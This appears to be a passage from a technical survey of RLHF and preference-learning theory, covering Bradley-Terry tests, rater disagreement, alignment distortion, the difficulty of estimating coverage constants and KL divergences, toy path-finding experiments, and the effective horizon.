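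Restoring realizability doesn't always help when there are many decisions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) study learning from a fixed dataset when the class contains the exact value function of every policy. They construct problems with only two actions, two candidate functions and a concentrability constant of at most 16. The number of samples any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. These problems are hard because the dataset includes states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations. Even when the data come from real policies, the number of samples needed grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with concentrability or the length of the task.

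Many positive results rely on a stronger condition called completeness, which requires the class to contain the result of applying a one-step planning update to any of its members. Adding a function to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, so a larger network is not guaranteed to help.

These barriers depend on not knowing how the environment will react, so they don't arise when a model writes a single response. They could matter when a model holds a conversation or operates software.

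### Testing the Bradley-Terry formula

Under Bradley-Terry, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds that A beats C equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C about 83% of the time. Now suppose half the raters give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Every rater follows Bradley-Terry exactly. In the pooled data, A still beats B and B still beats C 69% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, so no single reward function fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a model family can fit each individual's preferences without fitting those of the population.

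This example has no cycle, so a search for cycles would miss the failure. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) likewise shows that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive overall. Detecting the gap between 74% and 83% at two standard errors would take about 190 labels for each of the three pairs, which is one reason the largest tests use language models as judges.

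Most tests look for cycles, and their results need to be compared with the rate expected by chance. A rater who follows Bradley-Terry exactly and judges each pair once will produce a cycle in about 13% of triples when the responses are spaced one unit of reward apart. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. Rates like these are weak evidence about whether the formula holds.

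Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduced the role of chance by using the judge's probabilities, averaged over both orders of presentation. They compared responses from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weaker judge could not tell the responses apart. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles disappeared.

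The broadest test is by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items, repeatedly, in both orders and with four prompts. The tasks involved jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Suppose one score per item plus independent noise explained the choices. Then if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every case, they found more violations of this rule than such a model would produce, even with the prompt and order fixed. The typical excess was small, from 0.0002 to 0.09 in probability. The test also approximates the score gap by the gap in average win rates, so the results are strong evidence against such models but don't strictly refute all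 of them.

City populations have a true order, but most of the models still compared them intransitively. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, sometimes ranked Denver near the top and sometimes near the bottom. A judge can therefore be intransitive even when r* is well defined, although a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that judge's choices may not recover r*.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most cycles are noise, because removing them from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. The improvement supports cleaning the data, but it could also come from discarding near-ties. Fewer cycles also don't always mean better judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that in pairwise ranking, LLM judges that reasoned step by step were more accurate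 but also more intransitive.

Preference models more general than Bradley-Terry can represent cycles. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), one such model fitted cyclic data with perfect accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model reached 50% to 63%. The gap was guaranteed, because a model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The paper constructed its cycles by judging different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for another. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar construction. Both papers show that the general models can learn cycles if they exist, but not how common cycles are in human preferences.

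### Raters who disagree

The evidence that people differ from one another is stronger. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different labels half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six models because the differences averaged out. A reward model, however, learns from individual labels, so its r* may depend on whom the developer hired. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer without any underlying preference, in which case their labels may not reflect an r* at all.

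Chawla and colleagues found three patterns in human answers to the moral dilemmas. Answers in the largest, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, while those in another, with 26%, favored protecting people of high status. But according to a proposition reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot, in general, identify the distribution of rater types, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Fitting a mixture avoids this problem only by assuming the form of the mixture.

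Developers may accept a single reward function as an approximation, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) explicitly does. The resulting loss can be large in theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) supposes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))), where b measures how sharply users discriminate between options. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data.

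Some distortion is unavoidable if each user gives one comparison. For example, suppose b = 5, and 9% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 91% give A 0 and every other response 0.04. Users' choices between any two responses then split almost exactly evenly, so A doesn't stand out in the data, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. No method can guarantee a distortion below roughly b/2. Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no permitted alternative beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves that limit.

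Under a KL constraint, RLHF can do exponentially worse in b. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response C that π_ref almost never produces. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. Most users mildly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. The KL constraint prevents RLHF from moving much probability to C, so RLHF favors B instead. With b = 5, a minority of 2.5% is enough for this to happen, and A has nearly eight times B's average utility. With b = 10, the minority can be 0.016%, and A's average utility is more than 600 times B's.

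The example relies on a mismatch between the distribution of responses people compared and the distribution of those π_ref generates. Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, largely settles it by showing that RLHF with clipped rewards then has a distortion of order b, which is optimal up to a constant. When the two distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case is about b · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of their density ratio.

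The exponential result is therefore a poor objection to RLHF on fresh comparisons from π_ref, but a stronger one when developers reuse comparisons from other models. In the earlier example of a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, B is about 9.5, and b · B is 48 when b is 5. A developer could not establish B by checking samples, even with both models' log-probabilities, because B must hold for every possible response. Even in the matched case, with a distortion of 2.5, users would get only 40% of the average utility they could have had. Oko and colleagues show that RLHF is close to the best that any method can guarantee from such data, but this does not show that it serves a divided population well.

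## Why the coverage constants resist estimation

Even if a developer assumes realizability and the Bradley-Terry formula, the bounds still need a value for coverage, which is hard to estimate for four reasons. The comparator is unknown, the data may come from a source whose probabilities are unavailable, some constants are maxima over every possible response, and averages of density ratios depend on responses too rare to appear in a sample. Drawing more samples eventually solves the last problem, but it doesn't identify the comparator or establish a true maximum.

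### An unknown comparator

The comparator in Song and colleagues' analysis is the best policy under the true penalized objective. If the policy class is unrestricted, the comparator's density ratio to π_ref is exp(r*(x, y)/β)/Z(x), so computing its coverage requires the true reward r*. Substituting the reward model r̂ gives an estimate, but the exponential magnifies errors in r̂. With β = 0.1 and Z(x) held fixed, underestimating a response's reward by 0.3 makes its ratio about 20 times too small. The estimate is also least reliable when coverage is poor, because the responses that π_ref rarely generates can make the coverage constant large, and the reward model has the least information about them.

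Some comparators have a bounded coverage constant by construction. Suppose people read 100 responses sampled from π_ref and always pick the one with the highest true reward. They can pick a given response only if it appears among the 100, which has a probability of at most 100 times the response's probability under π_ref. The density ratio of this ideal best-of-100 policy therefore never exceeds 100, whatever people value. A pessimistic method needs coverage only of the comparator, so it can use this policy as π* with a known limit on C(π*). The resulting guarantee is weaker because it doesn't compare the trained model with policies that favor much rarer responses.

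### Data with unreadable probabilities

Preference datasets can contain responses from human writers, or from models whose owners don't release log-probabilities. The denominator of the density ratio is then unknown. *The Coverage Principle* considers a model that learns from a body of text, where the unknown probability is in the numerator. This is why Chen and colleagues consider it impossible in general to estimate either KL divergence or the coverage profile.

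Samples from the source aren't enough to estimate the coverage coefficient. Suppose there are two possible responses, the trained policy gives each half the time, and all one million responses in the dataset are the first one. The source might give the second response with probability 10^−7, in which case there is about a 90% chance of getting such a dataset. The probability could also be 10^−100. In the first case, the KL divergence of the policy from the source is about 7.4 and the coverage coefficient is 2.5 million. In the second, they are about 114 and 2.5 × 10^99. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, use a similar pair of distributions to prove that every estimator has unbounded worst-case error, however many samples it receives.

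Estimation is possible in principle if no density ratio exceeds a known limit F. Bu and colleagues show that, with k possible responses, the number of samples from the denominator distribution must be large compared with kF/log k. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same requirement. For responses only two tokens long, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives k = 2.5 billion, and with F = 1,000, kF/log k is about 10^11. These results treat the probabilities of different responses as unrelated. A method that assumes similar responses have similar probabilities can do better, but only as far as that assumption holds.

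McAllester and Stratos (2018) show in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that even proving coverage is poor is hard. They consider methods that produce a lower bound on KL divergence and are reliable for every pair of distributions. Given N samples from the data source q and complete knowledge of the trained policy p, such a method can almost never produce a bound above ln N.

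The proof uses a second source that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The density ratio of p to this second source never exceeds N, so the KL divergence is at most ln N. But N samples from the second source have at least a 25% chance of containing no draw from p, in which case they look exactly like samples from q. A reliable method therefore has to allow for the possibility that samples that seem to come from q came from the second source. With a million samples, ln N is about 13.8. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when both distributions are known only through samples.

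Chen and colleagues note that developers can estimate cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the data, and that it is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the data source from the model. The bound is loose because cross-entropy also includes the source's entropy, or unpredictability. Subtracting the entropy would fix this, but McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit on estimating it. A lower bound on entropy that is reliable for every distribution can rarely exceed ln(2kN²), where k now sets how rare the exceptions are (roughly one in k).

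Suppose a model's loss averages 2 nats (natural-log units) per token on 100-token responses, for a cross-entropy of 200. With a million samples and k = 100, the limit on the entropy bound is about 33. The developer cannot certify a KL divergence below 167, even if the model matches the source perfectly and the true value is 0. Chen and colleagues also prove that the coverage profile at N is at most KL/(ln N − 1). A KL bound of 167 therefore doesn't constrain the profile unless N exceeds about 10^73.

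### Maxima over every response

The largest density ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on uniform coverage or on Song and colleagues' global constant. If 10,000 responses from π all have ratios below 100, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the ratio exceeds 100 on less than about 0.03% of π's responses. But the sample doesn't limit how large the ratio can be on those responses.

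Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio on a response can be as large as exp(KL/π(y|x)), so knowing the KL divergence hardly helps. The limit of exp(2R′/β) derived earlier for RLHF applies to the exact maximizer of its objective. A real training run stops short of that maximizer, so the limit may not hold for the resulting model.

The maximum can also be infinite. Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives many responses a probability of exactly zero. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of how different sciences handle this problem, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish missing support from thin overlap, where the ratio exists but has no upper limit. They warn against treating missing support as noise. Clipping large weights makes an estimate more stable but adds no information about responses that the data source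 could never produce.

The survey overstates the effect of a single gap of this kind by claiming that it makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no overlap. A policy that gives an unreachable response 1% of the time and otherwise copies the data source has infinite density-ratio constants, but its distribution still overlaps with the source's by 99%.

### Heavy tails in long responses

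A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the density ratio is also a product. If the token ratios are independent under π_ref and have the same distribution, then for a response of T tokens

C(π) = 1 + χ² = (1 + χ² for one token)^T

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½ used in the penalty described earlier. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues give this formula as the reason that long sequences are so much harder than short ones.

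Even a small difference between π and π_ref raises the per-token factor above 1. Suppose each token is a choice between two options, and π_ref assigns each a probability of 0.5 while π assigns them 0.55 and 0.45. The factor for one token is then 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01.

| Tokens | KL divergence | exp(KL) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 12 | 145 |
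| 2,000 | 10.0 | 22,000 | 440 million |

At 2,000 tokens, about half of the coverage coefficient comes from responses that contain at least 1,198 of the favored tokens. The policy π averages 1,100 favored tokens per response and produces a response with at least 1,198 fewer than six times in a million. A developer who sampled 1,000 responses from π and averaged their density ratios would have a 99% chance of drawing none of these responses, and the estimate would usually be far too low. The same 1,000 responses would give the KL divergence to within about 0.14, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme ratios.

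Real tokens are not independent. If a model changes only its opening words and then continues as π_ref would, coverage stops growing after the opening. Changes that reinforce one another can make coverage grow faster than the formula predicts. The survey argues that exponential growth persists under weaker assumptions than independence, but the rate for a real model has to be measured.

Other summaries of the density ratio may not grow with sequence length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not vary with it. They also suggest measuring coverage of only the final answers on tasks where the reasoning doesn't matter. Answer-level coverage is never worse than coverage of whole responses and can be much better, since two models may word their reasoning differently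 and reach the same answer. But it is harder to compute, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it.

### How many samples importance sampling needs

Heavy tails also make it hard to evaluate a new policy from existing data. Importance sampling takes responses from π_ref and weights each by π/π_ref, so that weighted averages estimate averages under π. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when the logarithm of the ratio usually stays close to its average. With far fewer samples, even the weights, which should average 1, are likely to average much less.

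One of their examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to learn about 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2, so the threshold is roughly 3,700 sets of tosses. A calculation based on the variance of the weights, which depends on the coverage coefficient, gives about 2.8 million. The coverage coefficient can overstate the difficulty, but the requirement is exponential by either calculation.

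The threshold rises further for rare kinds of response. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) discusses a version of the theorem that uses the KL divergence of π restricted to the rare event. For a failure that π produces once in 10,000 responses, estimating the rate to within a small percentage takes about 10,000 times as many samples, if the density ratios on failures are similar to those on other responses.

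A sample that is too small can look adequate. A common check is whether the estimated variance of the weighted average is small, but until a large weight appears, all the weights are small and so is the estimated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check will very probably pass by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even though the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large. Their upper bound on the sample size at which the check passes is enormous, so the theorem alone has little practical relevance. The coin example is more persuasive, because the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

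They suggest checking instead whether one sample holds a large share of the total weight. This works better on the coin example, but they construct a case where it fails. Every ordinary outcome has a weight of ½, and one outcome in N carries the rest of the target's probability. Until that outcome is sampled, all the weights are equal, so the check doesn't detect the problem.

### What measured KL divergences imply

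A measured KL divergence still bounds the coverage coefficient from below, since the coefficient is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the coefficient can exceed this bound by any amount.

Song and colleagues measured the KL divergence from π_ref of models that they trained to write short summaries, using DPO and their hybrid method.

| Model size | Method | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient is at least |
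|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.90 | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Hybrid | 27.07 | 5.7 × 10^11 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 68.95 | 8.8 × 10^29 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | Hybrid | 48.98 | 1.9 × 10^21 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 44.90 means an average of at least 0.85 per token. The trained model typically gave each token it wrote a little over twice the probability that π_ref did. The total KL divergence had a standard deviation of 1.29 across training runs, and a change of that size changes the lower bound by a factor of about 3.6.

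These numbers describe the trained policies. The coverage constant for π* could be much smaller, so they don't undermine a guarantee that requires coverage of the comparator alone. But any constant that must cover the trained policy is at least as large as these numbers, including the global constant and the local constant for any KL ball that contains the policy.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward error of ε = 0.01, the limit √C · ε on the error that the smaller DPO model could exploit is at least 56 million. Reducing it to 1 would require an ε of about 2 × 10^−10, or some 3 × 10^19 comparisons if the squared error equals one divided by the number of comparisons. For the smaller hybrid model, the limit is at least 7,500, and reducing it to 1 would take about 6 × 10^11 comparisons. A constant of this size makes the RLHF bound thousands of times larger than any possible regret, although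 Song and colleagues describe the bound as never vacuous because the local constant is always finite.

A good model can have a vacuous bound, because density ratios reflect every change in wording, including changes that the reward model scores correctly. For example, if a model learns to open every summary with a phrase that π_ref uses one time in a thousand, its density ratios rise about a thousandfold.

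### When the probabilities are readable

Chen and colleagues allow one exception, distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model with readable probabilities. A computer can then calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at any point in a text by summing over the vocabulary.

A trained model and its reference policy are another exception, since the developer has both. The exact KL divergence between them still can't be computed, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that averaging the log density ratio over the trained model's responses gives an unbiased estimate. This estimate is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and they propose a less noisy alternative.

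Readable probabilities also offer a way around heavy tails and unknown maxima. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, reward errors on responses that π rarely writes can do only limited harm. Splitting the responses at a density ratio of M and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to those below it gives

average |error| under π ≤ √M · ε + P(π/π_ref > M), with responses from π

The last term is essentially the coverage profile at M, and a developer can estimate it by counting the sampled responses with ratios above M. If π gives some response a probability of 10^−6 and π_ref gives it 10^−30, that response alone adds 10^18 to the coverage coefficient but at most 10^−6 to this bound.

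The improvement depends on large ratios being rare. With ε = 0.01, the first term stays under 1 only if M is below 10,000, which is a log ratio of 9.2. The smaller DPO model's log ratio averaged 44.90, so the bound could be useful only if a minority of its summaries had far higher ratios and accounted for most of that average. The developer would also need to know ε, the error against true human reward.

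## Experiments in settings small enough to know the constants

A researcher who invents a task knows its true data distribution, and can calculate quantities that can't be calculated for a real language model. The researcher can then test whether a theory uses the right variable by checking whether that variable rises and falls with success. These experiments can't show how large the variable is in a real model, because the researcher's choices determine its size in the invented task.

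### A path-finding task

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the coverage profile, trained small GPT-2-style models to find paths through graphs. Each graph has a start, a destination and eight layers of four nodes in between. In six layers, only one node leads onward. In the other two, one even-numbered node and one odd-numbered node lead onward, so there are four valid paths. The data contain only one path per graph. At these forks, the path in 90% of graphs takes even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers, and in the other 10% it does the opposite. A calculation over half the graph's nodes determines which rule applies, and it was too hard for the models to learn during fine-tuning.

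The data always pair a given graph with the same path, so the density ratio is 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that path. The KL divergence of the data from the model is the average of −ln p, and the coverage profile at N is the share of graphs for which p is at most 1/N. During fine-tuning, KL kept improving, while the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse. Both predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N.

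Two idealized models show why. Both encode the two rules but can't determine which applies. The first gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5, and the second gives one path 0.9 and the other 0.1.

| | Model with 0.5 and 0.5 | Model with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage profile at N = 5 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success with 1 sample | 50% | 82% |
| Success with 5 samples | 97% | 94% |
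| Success with 10 samples | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Training to reduce KL moves a model from the first column towards the second, which helps a developer who will sample one response but hurts one who will sample ten.

The coverage profile's advantage as a predictor is partly built in. Success with N samples is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the predictor and the outcome are functions of the same p. The more informative finding is that ordinary training reached a stage where KL and coverage moved in opposite directions.

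A second experiment produced the earlier result that KL grows with sequence length while the coverage profile doesn't. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 5% of the graphs, half the layers had a choice between two nodes, and the models failed to learn the rule for choosing. A model that chooses at random at every fork finds the right path with probability 1/16 when there are 8 layers and 1/4,096 when there are 24. These graphs add 0.14 to the KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but they add 5% to the coverage profile at N = 10 in both cases. The profile is independent of length only for some values of N. At N = 100, the profile of a model choosing at random would be zero with 8 layers and 5% with 16 or 24.

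### Why coverage can be easier to learn than KL

Suppose a rare response has a true probability of 0.001 and a dataset contains 500 responses. The rare response has a 61% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the model that best fits the data gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every N, because the model misses a thousandth of the true distribution.

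Chen and colleagues generalize this to any model chosen by maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token prediction. With n training examples, they prove that with high probability

coverage profile at N ≤ constant × [fine complexity/(n · ln N) + coarse complexity/n]

Both complexity terms are logarithms of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. The fine term requires a close approximation, while the coarse term allows log-probabilities to be off by a fixed fraction of ln N and includes an allowance for unlucky data. Sequence length matters only through these complexities, and for one simple family of models they depend on it only logarithmically. For a similar family, Chen and colleagues construct cases where the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) for responses of H tokens, whichever member of the family the learner picks.

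The proof uses the fact that a model's log-likelihood drops by more than ln N, relative to the true distribution, whenever it gives a recorded response less than 1/N of its true probability. A model that did this often would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so maximum likelihood would not have chosen it if the true distribution belongs to the class.

The proof needs realizability here, but in the path-finding task the class of models that can't tell which rule applies excludes the truth. The best-fitting member of that class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its coverage profile at N = 5 stays at 0.10 however much training data there is. The experiment in which coverage got worse therefore illustrates what can happen when realizability fails. Chen and colleagues prove weaker results without realizability, including one for classes closed under mixing.

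The theorem also describes the exact maximum-likelihood model, which training may not reach in practice. Chen and colleagues construct a problem where the coverage profile does depend on sequence length after one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent over the data. Normalizing the gradients removes that dependence in their linear setting.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Developers save many checkpoints during training and have to choose one. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that needs only held-out examples and the checkpoints' probabilities. It compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting how often the other assigns the recorded response at least N times as much probability. Each checkpoint's score is its highest count, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

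With N = 4, the even-handed model would beat its rival in the idealized example above. On the 10% of graphs that follow the less common rule, it gives the right path five times the probability that the rival does, so the rival scores 0.10. On the other graphs the rival's advantage is only 1.8-fold, so the even-handed model gets the lower, winning score of 0. Selecting by cross-entropy would have favored the rival. In the actual experiment, the tournament also selected checkpoints with better best-of-N success than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

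The guarantee does not require realizability, but it uses a looser threshold for the winner than for the best candidate. Up to a constant factor, one version bounds the winner's coverage profile at N = 1,000,000 by the best candidate's profile at N = 100, plus 0.01 and a term that shrinks with more held-out data. A tournament can't detect a response that every candidate misses. It can help a developer choose a better model, but it doesn't provide that model's coverage constant.

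### How coverage changes during training

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task to test whether a different training objective could protect coverage. Each graph had eight valid paths. Pretraining taught the model to choose among them at random, and fine-tuning rewarded only one. Standard fine-tuning achieved the best cross-entropy and the best success rate with one sample. Three methods that stopped training on examples the model already fitted well did substantially better with eight samples. The comparison somewhat favors those methods because the experimenters chose each one's setting by its eight-sample success. The method the paper recommends, which measures progress against the starting model, did slightly worse here than the two simpler ones.

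Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose coverage, even with a perfect reward function. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind several methods for training language models, using exact gradients to exclude reward error and sampling noise. Its example has one prompt, and the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, so best-of-N would find it within a few samples. Yet before REINFORCE gets within ε of the best reward, that response's probability falls to about exp(−constant/√ε), and the number of training steps needed grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

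For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. REINFORCE raises a response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The second response gains more than twice as much as the first because it is four times as common. The first response's probability starts to fall, even though average reward is rising.

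A KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the policy to lose coverage of the best response during training. So even a developer who knew the starting model's coverage exactly could not infer from that alone that training would succeed. The proposed remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy, which allows a much stronger penalty. In a numerical run with a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training converged faster.

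For preference learning, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a more encouraging result. They analyze online DPO, with a new batch of comparisons in each round. If each batch is large enough, every round brings the policy into a region with better coverage of the target, which makes the next batch more informative. With other quantities fixed, reaching a parameter error of ε takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons when all the data come from the starting policy. Sampling from the current policy reduces this to roughly C · ln(1/ε) or 1/ε², whichever is larger. (Their C measures coverage of features rather than of individual responses.)

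The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues assume realizability, linear features and labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and their method finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss in each round. REINFORCE instead takes small steps on an objective where it can stall. The batch size that Kim and colleagues require also depends on C, so a developer couldn't confirm in advance that a batch was large enough.

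### Varying coverage on purpose

A direct test of the coverage theorems would change coverage and keep everything else fixed. Simulated preferences make this possible, but it is easy to change something else by accident. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) simulates 100 prompts with ten responses each and up to 3,000 comparisons, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model for two reward functions. One parameter sets coverage by making the reference policy more or less concentrated. Another shifts the reference policy towards one of the two reward functions, but changing it also meant recalibrating a constraint on the solution, so comparisons across its values don't isolate the effect of coverage, as the paper notes. Because the labels follow Bradley-Terry by design, the simulation also can't test whether the theory holds when preferences don't follow that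 model.

Researchers can manipulate a real model in a similar way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trains versions of a model that start with different probabilities of producing a target answer, rewarding only complete success. On one competition mathematics problem, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had first trained on the correct derivation reached about 85%, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. This supports the claim that starting probability matters, but the result comes from a single problem, and the extra training may have changed more than that probability.

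### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made a much larger comparison of calculated bounds with actual results in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They assembled 155 deterministic environments in which an agent makes many decisions in a row: 67 based on Atari games, 55 based on levels from the generated games in Procgen, and 33 grid mazes. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. A program visited every reachable state, tens of millions in some cases, and recorded the outcome of every action. They used these records to calculate several theoretical bounds for each environment, then compared the bounds with the number of steps that two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find an optimal policy.

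They also proposed a new quantity, the effective horizon, based on a simple planning algorithm. To choose an action, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, plays randomly to the end of the episode m times after each, and takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence. With A possible actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² · A^k · m steps in total. The effective horizon is H = k + log_A(m), for the k and m that let the algorithm solve the environment in the fewest steps, so that minimum is T² · A^H.

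| Bound | What it depends on | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Median factor between bound and PPO's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Covering length | Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Effective planning window | How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Strategic exploration | Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 |
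| Effective horizon | Depth of search and number of random trials | 0.81 | 31 |

The covering length is the quantity in this list most similar to global coverage, and it did badly on both measures. The bound for strategic exploration was the closest in size but ranked the environments poorly, so a bound can have roughly the right magnitude without reflecting what makes a problem hard. None of these bounds is a guarantee for PPO, since each comes from the analysis of another algorithm. For comparison, the number of steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77 with the number PPO needed.

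With the best cutoff, the effective horizon also correctly predicted in 86% of environments whether PPO would succeed within five million steps. Always predicting success would have been right in 61%. Much of the effective horizon's predictive power seems to come from whether an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of the 104 environments where this was true and 29% of the others.

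Laidlaw and colleagues found that property in the same 155 environments on which they tested the effective horizon, so the results there probably overstate its predictive power. A fairer test used 77 versions of the mazes with extra rewards to guide learning. In that test, the effective horizon predicted the change in the number of steps PPO needed better than the planning window did, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.20. For DQN, the planning window predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35.

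In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by replacing each action with the previous one with 25% probability. The original planning algorithm solved only 26 of the 155 environments. A version that used neural networks to generalize between states solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. This version's step counts correlated with PPO's at 0.83, though it needed separate tuning for each environment.

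Full-length Atari games have too many states to tabulate, so the original study could not calculate the effective horizon for them. Instead it compared learning curves in seven games. The planning algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two games, and beat only one of those two algorithms in three others.

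## Estimates made from samples of real language models

A developer with a reference policy π_ref and a reward model can learn a lot about the policy that maximizes the reward model's score, because that policy's density ratio to π_ref has a known formula. Researchers have used this formula and related results to estimate reward gains, reward uncertainty and the probabilities of rare outputs for real models. Most of them replace r* or π* with a computable substitute.

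### The best reward gain at a given KL penalty

Any average under the policy that maximizes a reward r with penalty β is a weighted average under π_ref, with weights exp(r/β)/Z. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, use this to write the gain over π_ref as a covariance. For one prompt and any second reward r′ used for evaluation,

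gain in r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/β)/Z), with responses from π_ref

To estimate the gain, a developer samples n responses from π_ref, scores them and computes

gain ≈ Σ pᵢ r′ᵢ − (1/n) Σ r′ᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The same samples give ln n + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ as an estimate of the optimal policy's KL divergence from π_ref. Repeating this for many values of β gives a frontier, the highest reward available at each KL divergence, without any training.

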